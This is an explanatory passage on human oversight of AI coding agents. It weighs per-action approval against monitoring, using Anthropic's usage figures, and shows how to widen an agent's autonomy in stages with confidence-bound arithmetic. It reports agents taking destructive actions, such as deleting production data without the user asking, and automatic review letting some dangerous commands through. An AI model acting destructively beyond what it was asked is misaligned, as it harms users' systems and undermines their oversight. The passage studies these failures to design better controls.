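Claude Code users shift toward the second approach as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

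Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. Because the interruption rate covers all turns, it doesn't show how closely people watch when auto-approval is on.

Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking doesn't catch errors that the agent is confident about, such as multiplying yen by 100 in the migration.

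Based on these patterns, Anthropic argues that regulators and companies should not require a person to approve every action, because such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says they should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells more agent work if approvals disappear, but its August 2026 experiment supports the argument. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

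Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. The agent took a harmful action as serious as deleting production data, without the user explicitly requesting it, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

Mandatory sign-off is most justified for actions that nobody can undo. A person watching an agent can stop a three-hour run that has gone wrong, but a command that deletes a table may finish before she has read it. Automatic review also misses some dangerous commands. Willison (2026) stresses that auto mode would have let through 11% of them in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

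Leaving the decision to each developer is also risky. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved most types of agent action without close review more often than other developers. Yet 65% of all respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A team-wide rule would hold people to that preference when they are busy.

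The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would interrupt people far less often than requiring it for every action.

People might pay more attention if they got fewer requests, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so sign-off should not be another permission prompt. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests they read plans more carefully, although many rejections may have nothing to do with safety. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were also less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. For the migration,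 a page showing the totals in each currency would give the person signing off something specific to check.

The agent should not decide which actions need human approval, because it can mistake a shared database for a test copy. The team can instead configure the database to reject any command to delete a column without a recorded approval.

### Widening an agent's autonomy in stages

A team that starts with close review needs a way to relax it. For example, suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of skin creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

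These thresholds guarantee a minimum number of cases, but passing them is reassuring only if the results were good. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without one, the limit would be about 0.6%. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not having appeared. Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the potential harm, which is usually smaller for a skin cream than for a heart drug.

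The 100 approvals are also weak evidence if physicians approve prescriptions as readily as developers approve permission prompts. It would be more informative to know how many prescriptions the physicians changed and whether they noticed a few deliberately wrong ones. Some errors appear only later, so each step should also wait until patients have had time to report side effects.

Weekly samples detect problems slowly. If the system made a serious error for 1% of patients and a physician checked 20 cases a week, she would have an 18% chance each week of seeing one. On average, she would find the first after about five weeks.

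For the shop's migrations, the team might first stop reading every line of conversion code and rely on the checks, while a person still signs off on live changes. It could require 59 consecutive migrations without a serious error, which would put the true rate of serious errors below 5% with 95% confidence. It should then compare that rate with the cost of an error, using the same rule as for deciding whether a review is worth its cost. Few teams run that many migrations in a year, so many would have to keep reviewing the code or also count similar database work.

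The team also needs to decide in advance when to return to closer review. One serious error that gets past the checks should be enough reason, and so should an unfamiliar kind of migration. A new model should go through at least a shortened version of the early steps, because the team's record is from the previous model.
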